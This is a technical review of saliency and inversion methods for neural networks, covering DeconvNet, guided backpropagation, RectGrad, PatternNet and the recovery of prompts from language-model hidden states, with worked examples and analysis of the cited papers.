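| 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 0.15 | 1.03 |
| 0.41 | 5.4 |

Returning all zeros for every input gives a relative error of exactly 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful once the constants reach about 0.15.

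Gilbert and colleagues prove that random Gaussian filters satisfy the condition with high probability if the filters are long enough and the input has enough channels. The requirement grows with 1/δₖ², so halving δₖ makes it four times as strict. On artificial one-dimensional signals that met all the assumptions, the reconstruction error was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2.

### How well a trained network meets the condition

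The same group tested the condition on VGGNet, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier. For one of its last convolutional layers, they found sparse codes that reproduce the layer's real input and measured how much Wᵀ changed the codes' length. The ratio of the new length to the old stayed close to 1, and they estimated δₖ to be roughly 0.05 or less. If both constants were that small, the theorem would guarantee a fairly good reconstruction.

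But the condition has to hold for every sparse code, and they could only measure a sample. Their other measurements show that it fails badly for some codes. A layer's coherence is the largest absolute dot product between two of its filters after scaling them to length 1. In this layer it was 0.41 for the trained filters and 0.067 for random ones. Consider a code that uses the two most similar filters with values 1 and −1 (or 1 and 1, if their dot product is negative). Its squared length is 2, but multiplying by Wᵀ reduces that to 2 − 2 × 0.41 = 1.18, a drop of 41%. So δ₂ₖ is at least 0.41, and the bound is more than 5. The first layer's coherence was even higher, at 0.943.

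Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that the high coherence conflicts with their assumptions but conclude that the condition still holds in practice. That may be true for typical activations, but then the support for reversing VGGNet comes from the measurements, because the theorem gives no useful guarantee for that network.

The measured reconstructions were only moderately good. Each was made by passing the activations after one of the first four pooling layers forward through the next layer's filters and back through the transposes, then scaling the result to the original length.

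| Filters | Error in the activations | Error in the decoded image |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.90 to 1.05 | 0.33 to 0.69 |
| Random | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| None (random activations) | 1.41 | 0.44 to 0.86 |

The reconstructed activations were clearly better than random ones, but by this measure they were about as far from the originals as all zeros would be. The images look better because they came from a separately trained decoding network. That network also received the pooling switches, and it produced rough outlines of objects even from random activations. The theorem covers only one layer and assumes that pooling picks one maximum from a filter's whole feature map, whereas VGGNet pools over small windows.

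### Inversion by search and by trained networks

Methods designed for reconstruction do not rely on a single pass through transposed weights. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and changed the image step by step until its representation matched a given one. If Φ(x) is the representation of x and Φ₀ is the target, they minimised

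‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x),

where R penalises images with extreme pixel values or abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Each step uses backpropagation, but what goes in at the top is the mismatch across the whole layer, and the search takes hundreds of steps.

Applied to a copy of AlexNet, the method recovered photographically faithful images from all the convolutional layers, though images from deeper layers were blurrier. The average error rarely exceeded 20%, and for the last layer, which has 1,000 class scores, it was only 8.5%. This error is the distance between the two images' representations, relative to the usual distance between the representations of different photographs, so a low error doesn't mean that the images themselves match closely. From the last layer, different random starts led to visibly different images, some with several copies of a flamingo in new places.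 With a weaker penalty, the error fell to 5.3%, but the images barely looked natural. Many images fit the same scores, and the penalty influences which of them the search finds.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to predict the image from the representation. Since they trained it to minimise the squared error in the pixels, its ideal output is the average of all natural images that share the representation. Blur in the output therefore shows what the representation leaves undetermined. Their network recovered colours and the rough positions of objects even from AlexNet's last layer, while Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had not.

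An inverse network can also add information missing from the representation. When Dosovitskiy and Brox gave theirs edge features computed from grey-scale photographs, it often coloured the grass and sky correctly because it had learned what photographs usually look like.

Good reconstruction does not require a trained classifier. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, applied the search method to a 19-layer VGG network with random weights. They recovered a photograph of a monkey well from every convolutional and pooling layer, and its rough contours from the first two fully connected layers. The trained network gave worse images, which rarely showed even contours when reconstructed from its fifth pooling layer. For their main experiments, they drew several sets of random weights for each layer and kept the set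 that best reconstructed one reference image. This gives the untrained network some help, but random weights drawn without this selection also produced lower reconstruction errors than the trained ones.

### Language models and their prompts

A recent, much more general result about recovering inputs applies to text. A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, called the hidden state. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design, a token's hidden state depends on that token and the ones before it, so the last token's state depends on the whole prompt.

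Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that language models are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give different final hidden states for the last token. If a model uses only sufficiently smooth functions, the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the states differ. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of making the two states equal. Gradient descent cannot compress a region with volume into a set without any, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

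The theorem does not cover networks with ReLUs, which have a corner at zero, and does not establish how far apart the states are. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore tested real models, comparing about five billion pairs of prompts, and found no two with the same state. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt one token at a time by trying candidates until the hidden state matches. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try next and forward passes to confirm them. With GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the states at every position, even though the last state alone identifies the prompt in principle.

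Later work has refined the result:

- von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the theory to every layer. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, no two prompts had the same state at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but a few did with 4-bit activations.
- Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used gradient descent to recover ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last layer. They recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% when they allowed more steps and more candidates. Most of the errors were common function words. SipIt was at least 27 times faster and made no errors in their comparison.
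- *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from hidden states to the probabilities that a model gives for the next token.

A hidden state may contain the whole prompt without the model using all of it. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) compared the directions in which the hidden states of different prompts differ with the directions in which a small change most affects the prediction. On a scale where 1 means the two coincide, five models scored between 0.33 and 0.77. Much of the difference between prompts therefore lies in directions that affect the prediction less.

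*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that preserved information explains little by itself. The paper studies causal abstraction, a way to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a map from hidden states to the algorithm's variables, change parts of the hidden states, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated and different inputs always produce different hidden states, then under some further assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for a simple grammatical task that they could not perform. Simpler maps are more informative, because the models needed less complicated maps as training progressed.

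### From a whole layer to one neuron

All of these results concern a whole hidden layer or a whole hidden state, whereas an attribution is about one neuron. The difference matters even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a layer has two neurons with weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). For the input (3, 2), their activations are 3 and 5. The first pixel equals the first activation, and the second pixel equals the difference between the two, so one can write the input as a sum of two shares:

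3 · (1, −1) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, −3) + (0, 5) = (3, 2).

Both shares are wrong as attributions. The first neuron's share assigns −3 to the second pixel, which has no effect on that neuron. The second neuron's share assigns 0 to the first pixel, which contributed 3 of that neuron's 5 units of activation.

Transposed weights give the shares 3 · (1, 0) and 5 · (1, 1), which mark the right pixels for each neuron but add up to (8, 5) instead of the input, (3, 2). Shares can both mark the right pixels and add up to the input if the weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The two reversal theorems assume something close to this, so they may seem to support attribution as well as reconstruction.

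In Arora and colleagues' linear model, a neuron responds to its own share of the generated input (the signal) and to the other neurons' shares (the noise). When the input is much larger than the layer, the signal accounts for most of the neuron's activation. But this result covers only one linear layer and an input built from such shares. Photographs are not built that way, and neither group proves that a neuron's share of a reconstructed photograph made the neuron fire.

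Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the AlexNet class scores that matter most for classification contribute little to reconstructing the image. They took a picture of a red apple, made green and blue versions, and reconstructed each from all 1,000 class scores, then from only the five highest, and then from all except those five. Most of the information about the image was in the 995 lower scores. When they activated a single class neuron and set the rest to zero, the result looked like an average of all images of the class, and for some classes it was hard to interpret.

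The theorems also hold for untrained networks. Arora and colleagues say so explicitly, and Gilbert and colleagues prove their condition for random filters. Random filters can still be useful, since a classifier trained on top of three layers of them labelled 74.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 89.3% for learned filters. But if transposed weights can recover the input whether or not the filters have learned anything, a recognisable picture is not evidence of what a neuron has learned to detect.

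Finally, the ReLU theorem does not cover DeconvNet's usual starting point. Zeiler and Fergus set every activation in the layer to zero except one. That makes k equal to 1, and no t can satisfy 1 < t < 1². The single activation also violates the requirement that no entry of h be much larger than the rest. The first theorem about reversed passes that start from one neuron came later, from Nie and colleagues, who concluded that guided backpropagation largely recovers the image.

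## The case that the reversed pass redraws the image

Nie and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Zeiler and Fergus. They argue that guided backpropagation mostly copies the input image, whichever class is selected, and that DeconvNet does the same when the network has max pooling. They prove a version of this for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing that a recognisable picture could reflect. For trained networks, they rely on a looser argument and experiments.

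### A random network with one convolutional layer

The network in the main theorem takes an image x, scaled to length 1. Its convolutional layer has N filters, w₁, …, w_N, with p weights each, and applies them to J patches of the image, y₁, …, y_J. A ReLU follows, and then a fully connected layer computes the class scores. The score for class k is

f_k(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼₖ · ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ),

where Vᵢⱼₖ is the weight that connects filter i at patch j to class k. Every weight in both layers is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance c².

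Selecting class k sends the coefficient Vᵢⱼₖ down to filter i at patch j. Guided backpropagation replaces negative coefficients with zero and drops the filters that did not fire on the patch. It then multiplies each remaining filter by its coefficient, adds up the results and places the sum at the patch's position in the picture. Patch j therefore contributes

Σᵢ max(Vᵢⱼₖ, 0) · 1[wᵢ · yⱼ > 0] · wᵢ.

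With many filters, this sum is close to N times the average of a single term. The coefficients and the filters are independent, so that average is the product of two simpler averages. One of these, the average of max(V, 0), is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c, for every class, so the choice of class doesn't affect the approximation.

What remains is the average of w · 1[w · y > 0], which counts a filter as zero if it did not fire. Split each filter into a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along the patch determines whether the filter fires. The part at right angles is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so it averages to zero. The part along the patch is a Gaussian number that counts only when it is positive, and its average is again c/√(2π). So

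average of w · 1[w · y > 0] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖.

If c = 1 and the patch is (3, 4), which has length 5, the average is about 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.24, 0.32). Each filter is random noise, but the filters that fire on a patch all point at least slightly towards it, and adding them together recovers the patch up to scale.

The formula restores a patch's direction, meaning the ratios between its pixel values, but not its contrast. The patch (0.3, 0.4) is ten times fainter than (3, 4), but both give (0.24, 0.32). Adding up the overlapping patches gives each pixel a score equal to its original value multiplied by the sum of 1/‖y‖ over the patches that contain it. Nie and colleagues state the theorem as s(x) ≈ x, where s(x) is the rescaled picture, but that approximation also requires the patches to have roughly equal lengths. Patches in an ordinary photograph don't, so the theorem predicts a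 copy in which faint texture stands out as much as bold texture.

The published proof corrects an error that Leon Sixt found in the original, according to the paper's acknowledgements. The corrected average is right, but one intermediate step is still wrong. Lemma 1 replaces any filter that did not fire with zero, whereas the proof spreads such filters over all directions at right angles to the patch. Both versions average to zero, so the theorem still holds. The error changes only a variance in the companion proof about the gradient, not that proof's conclusion.

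The number of filters needed grows with the patch size, p. A network needs at most about p/ε² filters to bring the average within ε of its expected value, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, p is 27, so about 2,700 filters are enough for an ε of 0.1. (With c = 1 the target has a length of only 0.4, so this error is still a quarter of the target's length.) In a fully connected layer, every neuron's patch is the whole image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, p is 150,528, and the same formula gives about 15 million neurons. Nie and colleagues conclude that clear pictures depend on the local connections of convolutional networks as well as on the backward ReLU.

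### Why the gradient and DeconvNet give noise

The gradient uses the same filters but keeps the negative coefficients. Since V is as often negative as positive, the pass subtracts about as many of the firing filters as it adds, and the patch cancels out, leaving a remainder that grows only like √N. Nie and colleagues show that this remainder is approximately Gaussian noise. The gradient is correct to be noisy here, because the class scores of a random network depend on the pixels in a random way.

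DeconvNet removes the negative coefficients but uses every filter, including those that did not fire. The average of all the filters is zero, so DeconvNet also gives noise. Its formula for this network does not contain the image, for the same reason that its results in the small network computed by hand did not change with the input. The theorem treats the noise as independent from pixel to pixel, which is not quite right because every patch shares the same filters, and any imbalance among them repeats across the picture. However, the repeated pattern is unrelated to the photograph.

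Guided backpropagation copies the image only when it uses both ReLUs. The forward ReLU picks out the filters that resemble the patch, and the backward ReLU keeps those filters from cancelling each other out.

In DeconvNet, max pooling substitutes for the forward ReLU, because the switches nearly always send the signal to a position where the filter fired. Nie and colleagues formalize this by assuming that max pooling selects a position if and only if the filter fired there. Under this assumption, DeconvNet's formula becomes the one for guided backpropagation.

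Only half of that assumption is close to the truth. Suppose a pooling window has four positions and the filter fires at each with probability one half, independently. In 15 cases out of 16, the filter fired at the winning position. But it fires at two positions on average and only one can win, so the switches discard about half of the positions that should count. This removes terms from the sum without adding filters that point away from the patch, so the picture should still be recognisable. Nie and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of exception. They note that more filters can make guided backpropagation's copy arbitrarily accurate, while DeconvNet's can never be perfect, and they suggest this is one reason for the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet pictures.

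### Deeper random networks

In a deeper network, the coefficients that reach the first layer are no longer single weights, because the signal has passed through the layers above. Nie and colleagues argue that in a random network these coefficients still behave like independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, and that depth therefore barely changes the pictures. They assume very wide layers and ignore the effect of any single weight on whether its neuron fires.

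The approximation ignores the slight effect that each weight in the higher layers has on whether its filter fires. This is odd, since the theorem for the first layer depends on that effect, without which the firing filters would not average to the patch. If the higher layers keep the effect too, guided backpropagation should partly recover each hidden layer's activations on the way down, and the filters that fired most strongly should get the largest coefficients. Weighting filters by their activations restores contrast as well as direction, because the average of ReLU(w · y) · w is (c²/2) · y. With c = 1, the patch (3, 4) gives (1.5, 2), and (0.3, 0.4) gives (0.15, 0.2). So the approximation probably understates how well guided backpropagation copies the image in a deep random network.

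### Experiments with random weights

Nie and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on a photograph of a tabby cat. Their three-layer convolutional network had 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, applied in steps of two, and their fully connected network had 4,096 hidden neurons. They also used VGG-16, the 16-layer classifier on which Gilbert and colleagues had tested their theorem, but gave it random weights.

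| Random network | Guided backpropagation | DeconvNet | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer convolutional | Recognisable | Noise | Noise |
| The same, with max pooling | Recognisable | Recognisable | Noise |
| Three-layer fully connected | Noise | Noise | Noise |
| VGG-16 | Recognisable, with fine detail | Recognisable, with fine detail | Noise |

All twelve results agree with the theory. In a further test, guided backpropagation's picture improved as the convolutional network gained filters or the fully connected network gained neurons. Because computing power was limited, the photograph was shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected network, which also reduced the number of neurons it needed. Even so, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

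So a sharp cat in a guided backpropagation picture is no evidence that the network has learned to recognise cats. These experiments don't yet show where the picture comes from in a network that has learned to recognise them.

### The looser argument for trained networks

Trained weights are neither random nor independent, so the theorems don't apply to them. Nie and colleagues expect the reversed pass through a trained network to copy only part of the image. Trained filters match a small share of all possible patterns, and a patch that resembles none of them activates nothing and is missing from the output. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so patches without edges tend to disappear. Later convolutional layers remove more patches.

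This explains why the pictures would be incomplete. To explain why they would also be the same for every class, Nie and colleagues look at the first fully connected layer of trained VGG-16. They plotted a histogram of the incoming weights for each of two randomly chosen neurons. The histograms were nearly identical, both roughly Gaussian and narrow. They infer that guided backpropagation gives almost the same picture, F(x), for every neuron in this layer. The picture for a class is a weighted sum of those neurons' pictures, and the backward ReLU makes all the weights non-negative. After rescaling, the sum is therefore about F(x) for every class.

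The last step is sound if the neurons' pictures are alike, but the histograms can't establish that. A histogram records how many weights take each value, not which inputs they belong to. Neurons with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have identical histograms, but the backward ReLU leaves (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. The histograms are also the same for the gradient, which does change from class to class.

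The backward ReLU offers a better reason. Two long random vectors are usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity near 0 (1 means they point the same way). Setting their negative entries to zero raises the similarity to 1/π, or about 0.32, because both vectors then have only non-negative entries. Under DeconvNet's rule, each further wide random layer brings them closer, to about 0.49 after two layers and 0.60 after three. This makes it plausible that signals from different neurons become alike as they pass back through the network. But the calculation again assumes random weights, so for trained networks the claim that the class hardly matters depends on experiments.

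### Training only some of the layers

Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer, left all later layers random, and ran guided backpropagation. As they extended the trained part from the first convolutional layer to the fifth and last block of convolutional layers, more of the photograph disappeared from the output. Loading trained weights into the rest of the network, including all the fully connected layers, made almost no further difference.

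They also did the reverse, leaving one layer random and training the rest. The picture was blurry when the first layer was random, and sharp but with much of the background when the random layer was in the third block. When it was in the fifth block, the picture was sharp and the background was gone, as in the fully trained network. The early layers therefore affect the picture more than the later ones.

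The paper's strongest evidence that the pictures do not explain classifications is that they look the same when the network's fully connected layers are random. Those layers turn features into class scores, so a network in which they are random cannot classify anything. The paper's measurements with different classes and with slightly altered images support the same conclusion.

The experiment also shows that the pictures carry some information about the trained network. Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel its neighbour to the left. The results looked similar at first glance, but the edge detector marked every horizontal change in brightness, while guided backpropagation left out parts of the background. Which parts it leaves out depends on the trained convolutional layers. If a patch activates no filters, small changes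 to it have no effect on any class score, so leaving it out reflects how the network works. In their abstract, Nie and colleagues call the recovery "unrelated to the network decisions". That is accurate for a random network, but in a trained one the picture may show which patches the convolutional layers respond to, though not which of them count for the chosen class.

Nie and colleagues judged most of these pictures by eye, using a handful of photographs. They got similar results with ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier with skip connections that let signals bypass some layers. The pictures from ResNet-50 also had a grid-like texture, which they tentatively attributed to the skip connections.

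Later work has mostly refined this account. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) tested saliency maps by deleting the pixels they ranked highest. Maps from a completely randomised ResNet34 scored slightly better than maps of pure noise, which suggests that the architecture alone directs a reversed pass towards useful pixels. *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* (2023) reports that guided backpropagation tends to emphasise edges whether or not they matter, so it could not show that the network under study also used pixels far from any edge. The paper therefore measures the effect of patterns instead of single pixels. It finds the main patterns in a set of training patches, adds a little of one to the image, and computes a guided version of the resulting change in the output. This variant did reveal the use of pixels away from edges, but it still removes negative signals, so it may share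 some of guided backpropagation's insensitivity to the chosen output.

*Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) offers a partial rebuttal. It reports that guided backpropagation pictures do contain information that distinguishes classes, and proposes a way to enhance it. This is compatible with Nie and colleagues' result for trained networks, because that result is an approximation and two pictures that look identical may still differ slightly in a systematic way. But someone looking at a single unprocessed picture would not see the difference.

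### RectGrad, an attempted repair

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tried to keep the clarity of guided backpropagation while restoring the map's link to the network's decision. They believe gradient maps are noisy because networks pass irrelevant features forward. To test this, they covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 block of random values and trained a classifier on the altered images. The corner was useless for classification, but its gradient scores were still non-zero.

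Their method, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, removes such features during the backward pass. Let a be a neuron's activation and R the signal that reaches it from above. RectGrad passes R down only if a · R exceeds a threshold τ. For example, suppose an output equals a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ and the activations are (3, 2, 1, 0). The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. Guided backpropagation would pass the signals for a₁ and a₂, while RectGrad with τ = 10 would pass only the one for a₂. Both methods block the signal for a₃ because a₃ lowers the output, even though it has the largest effect.

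The user picks a percentile q, and RectGrad sets τ in each layer so that q per cent of the products fall below it. At the end, RectGrad multiplies the scores by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero.

Kim and colleagues prove that RectGrad includes the older methods as special cases. An activation after a ReLU is never negative, so a · R is positive exactly when the neuron is active and the signal is positive. With τ = 0, RectGrad's rule is therefore the same as guided backpropagation's. To get DeconvNet, they add a tiny positive number to every activation, so only the sign of R matters. The proofs are correct, but the complete maps match only if one also multiplies the DeconvNet or guided backpropagation picture by the image and removes the negative values.

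The similarity is a reason to suspect that RectGrad also copies the image. Kim and colleagues found that its maps hardly changed for q between 20 and 80. They think this happens because most activations are zero, which keeps τ near zero and makes the method behave like guided backpropagation. They say q has to exceed 80 before the maps highlight important regions instead of reconstructing the input, and they used 98 for most comparisons.

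They argue that Nie and colleagues' analysis should not apply at such settings because the product of activation and signal is not Gaussian and the threshold varies from layer to layer. Neither reason is convincing, because the theorem needs Gaussian weights, not Gaussian products, and its main step still holds with a threshold. In the random three-layer network, whether a filter passes depends on its coefficient and its component along the patch. The perpendicular component doesn't affect this and still averages to zero, so the surviving filters still add up to a multiple of the patch. Raising τ mainly makes fainter patches fade, since high-contrast patches produce larger activations. The result would look sparser and more selective without depending any more on the class.

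Kim and colleagues did report encouraging tests. RectGrad gave the useless corner much less weight than most other methods. When they altered images slightly to change the classifier's prediction, RectGrad's maps often changed too, although in some cases no method's maps changed much. They also replaced pixels in CIFAR-10 images with a constant, in the order each method gave, and retrained the classifier on the altered images. In the table below, lower scores are better in both columns.

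| Method | Replacing the highest-ranked pixels first | Replacing the lowest-ranked pixels first |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

RectGrad has the best score in both columns. But in the first, multiplying the gradient by the input does almost as well, so the threshold may contribute little there. The second column is better evidence that RectGrad finds pixels the classifier does not need.

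Other groups did not find the repair successful. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, also retrained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and a collection of bird photographs, and found that RectGrad did about as well as guided backpropagation. RectGrad's maps also changed too little when they randomised the weights of ResNet-50. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, used the recommended q of 98 and found that RectGrad's maps depend little on the weights of the later layers.

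Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, tested why RectGrad is insensitive to the class. For each photograph, they made one map for VGG-16's highest-scoring class and another for its lowest, then measured the similarity of the two maps' edge patterns, with 1 meaning a perfect match in rank order. RectGrad scored 0.99, the same as guided backpropagation, while the gradient scored 0.44. When they changed RectGrad's rule to compare the absolute value of a · R with the threshold, so that strong negative signals could also pass, the similarity fell to 0.72. Much of RectGrad's insensitivity to the class therefore comes from removing negative signals, as guided backpropagation also does, rather than from the threshold.

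Kim and colleagues had already considered and rejected a similar change, which kept RectGrad's rule at the final layer and used absolute values in all the others. The resulting maps often highlighted the background or missed the distinctive parts of the object, and Kim and colleagues took this as a sign that the changed rule was wrong.

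## The case that transposed weights point in the wrong direction

Nie and colleagues' objection concerns what the backward ReLU does to the signal, so it does not apply to the gradient. Another objection, from statistics, applies to the gradient too and arises even for a single linear neuron with no ReLU. A neuron's weights extract a quantity from the input, but they can differ a lot from how that quantity appears in the input.

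### Weights that cancel a distractor

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) raised the problem for brain recordings. Researchers train linear classifiers to distinguish mental states using readings from many sensors, and they often assume that the sensors with large weights picked up the relevant activity. Suppose one sensor records that activity plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor gets as large a weight as the first even though it recorded none of the activity. A surgeon who used the weights to locate the activity could operate in the wrong place.

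Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, turned the same example against reversed networks. Their input has two parts. The signal varies with the quantity y that the neuron should detect, and the distractor varies independently of y:

x = (1, 0)·y + (1, 1)·ε.

The neuron needs the weights w = (1, −1) to output y for every value of ε. For example, if y is 1 and ε is 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 3 − 2 = 1.

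Without ReLU or pooling, the gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation all send the output back by multiplying it by the same weights. Their common result, scaled so that the neuron would respond to it with y, is (0.5, −0.5)y, whereas the signal in the input is (1, 0)y. All three methods therefore mark x₂ as strongly as x₁, although y has no influence on x₂.

In this example, the distractor alone determines which way the weights point. If its direction changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the weights become (1, −0.5), even though the signal is unchanged. If the signal changes to (1, 0.5) and the distractor stays at (1, 1), the weights become (2, −2), which point in the same direction as the original weights. With more than two inputs, the weights can point in more directions, but they must still be perpendicular to every distractor they cancel.

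An uninformative input can get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, channel x₁ correlates with the class at 0.83 and channel x₂ at only 0.04, which is chance level. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁ because x₂ helps remove noise from x₁. The classifier's output correlates with the class at 0.92.

Arora and colleagues' reversal theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes that the inputs are generated from the transposed weights, which makes each neuron's signal point along its weights.

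### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a quantity a filter, and the direction in which the input moves when the quantity changes a pattern. To find the pattern a, write the input as

x = a·y + d

and require that the remainder d be uncorrelated with y. Everything in the input that varies linearly with y then belongs to the signal. Taking the covariance of both sides with y gives cov[x, y] = a · var[y]. Since y = wᵀx, the covariance on the left is cov[x]w and the variance on the right is wᵀcov[x]w, so

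a = cov[x]w / (wᵀcov[x]w).

In the example, suppose y has variance 1 and ε has variance 4. Then x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying this covariance matrix by the weights gives (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The denominator is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), the true direction of the signal. Other variances give the same answer.

Haufe and colleagues prove that each set of weights has exactly one such pattern. They add that if a classifier's weights extract the wrong quantity, the pattern will be for that wrong quantity. The pattern also depends on the data, so the same neuron can have different patterns on different collections of images. Filters and patterns are sure to agree only if the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, which is not true of photographs because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

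### Scoring an estimate of the signal

No one knows the true signal for a neuron in a trained network, so Kindermans and colleagues needed an indirect test. Let S(x) be an estimate of the signal. If it has captured everything in the input that varies with y, nobody should be able to predict y from what is left over, x − S(x). Their quality measure is

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(wᵀx, vᵀ(x − S(x))),

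where a regression finds the weights v that best predict y from the remainder. A score of 1 means that the remainder contains no linear trace of y.

Suppose y and ε both have variance 1. Subtracting the reversed pass's estimate, (0.5, −0.5)y, leaves 0.5y + ε in both inputs. This remainder has a correlation of about 0.45 with y, so that estimate's score is 0.55. Subtracting the pattern's estimate, (1, 0)y, leaves only ε, so its score is 1.

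The measure has two weaknesses. It cannot penalise an estimate that returns the whole input, since this leaves no remainder. It also favours patterns by design, because the formula for a pattern is derived by requiring the remainder to be uncorrelated. A pattern should therefore score well on any data similar to the data used to compute it. It is less clear in advance how well the weights will score.

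### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

A ReLU complicates the estimate because the neuron outputs zero when its sum is negative. Suppose the input is (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, and the weights are (1, −1). The sum is then 1 or −1, and the formula gives the pattern (0.5, −0.5). But the neuron is active only when the input is (1, 0), so x₂ contributes nothing to what the next layer receives.

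Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate separate patterns for positive and negative sums. The one for positive sums is

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x]E[y]),

where E is the average over all inputs and E₊ the average over inputs that make the sum positive. In the example, E[y] is 0 and E₊[xy] is (1, 0), so a₊ is (1, 0).

PatternNet runs the gradient's reversed pass with the usual masks and switches but uses a₊ in place of each neuron's weights, which gives an estimate of the signal in the input. PatternAttribution uses the entry-by-entry product of w and a₊ to estimate how much each part of the signal contributed to the output. For the neuron with the distractor, the product is (1, −1) ⊙ (1, 0) = (1, 0). The entries of this product always add up to 1, so for a linear neuron the scores add up to the output. Both methods must compute the patterns from training data, but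 only once per network.

Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea neuron by neuron on a trained VGG-16. They computed the patterns from half of the ImageNet training images, fitted v on the other half, and measured quality on the 50,000 validation images. They published the scores only as plots. Random directions captured almost no signal. The weights captured some in the first layer, where filters and patterns are similar, but did little better than random directions in higher layers. Patterns did much better than weights in all layers. Using separate patterns for positive and negative sums helped mainly in the fully connected layers.

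The poor score of the weights suggests that distractors are a problem in trained image classifiers as well as in the two-input example.

They also tested whole attribution maps by degrading images. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the patches by total attribution and replaced up to 100 of them, about 16% of the image, with their average colour. A faster fall in the probability of the original class indicated a better map. PatternAttribution performed best by a large margin, and a random order performed worst. But maps based on the single linear pattern did worse than maps based on the weights, although that pattern had captured the signal of individual neurons far better.

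So a good estimate for each neuron does not guarantee a good map for the network. Later work found that PatternNet's output also stops depending on the selector, a further problem that the neuron-by-neuron test could not reveal. The degradation test also applies a different standard from the one that motivated the method. Maps score well on it if they find pixels that affect the model's output, and a distractor can affect the output. In the two-input example, setting x₂ to zero changes the output from y to y + ε.

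### What counts as a correct explanation

The main reply, which builds on that last point, is that an explanation should describe the function the model computes. The neuron has a weight of −1 on x₂, so if a faulty sensor adds 10 to x₂, the output will be 10 too low, as the gradient predicts. A map that gives x₂ a score of zero omits this dependence. On this view, a large weight on a distractor is a true finding about the model.

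Kindermans and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish between explaining a model's function, its signal and its attribution, and they regard the gradient as explaining the function. They criticize methods whose output is close to the weights but is presented as the signal. Their criticism therefore applies to Zeiler and Fergus's reading of DeconvNet, but not to Simonyan and colleagues' gradient when read as a derivative.

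Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging how much each one changes the expected prediction as features become known one at a time. The interventional version breaks the correlations between known and unknown features, while the observational version keeps them. They argue that the right choice between the two depends on the application.

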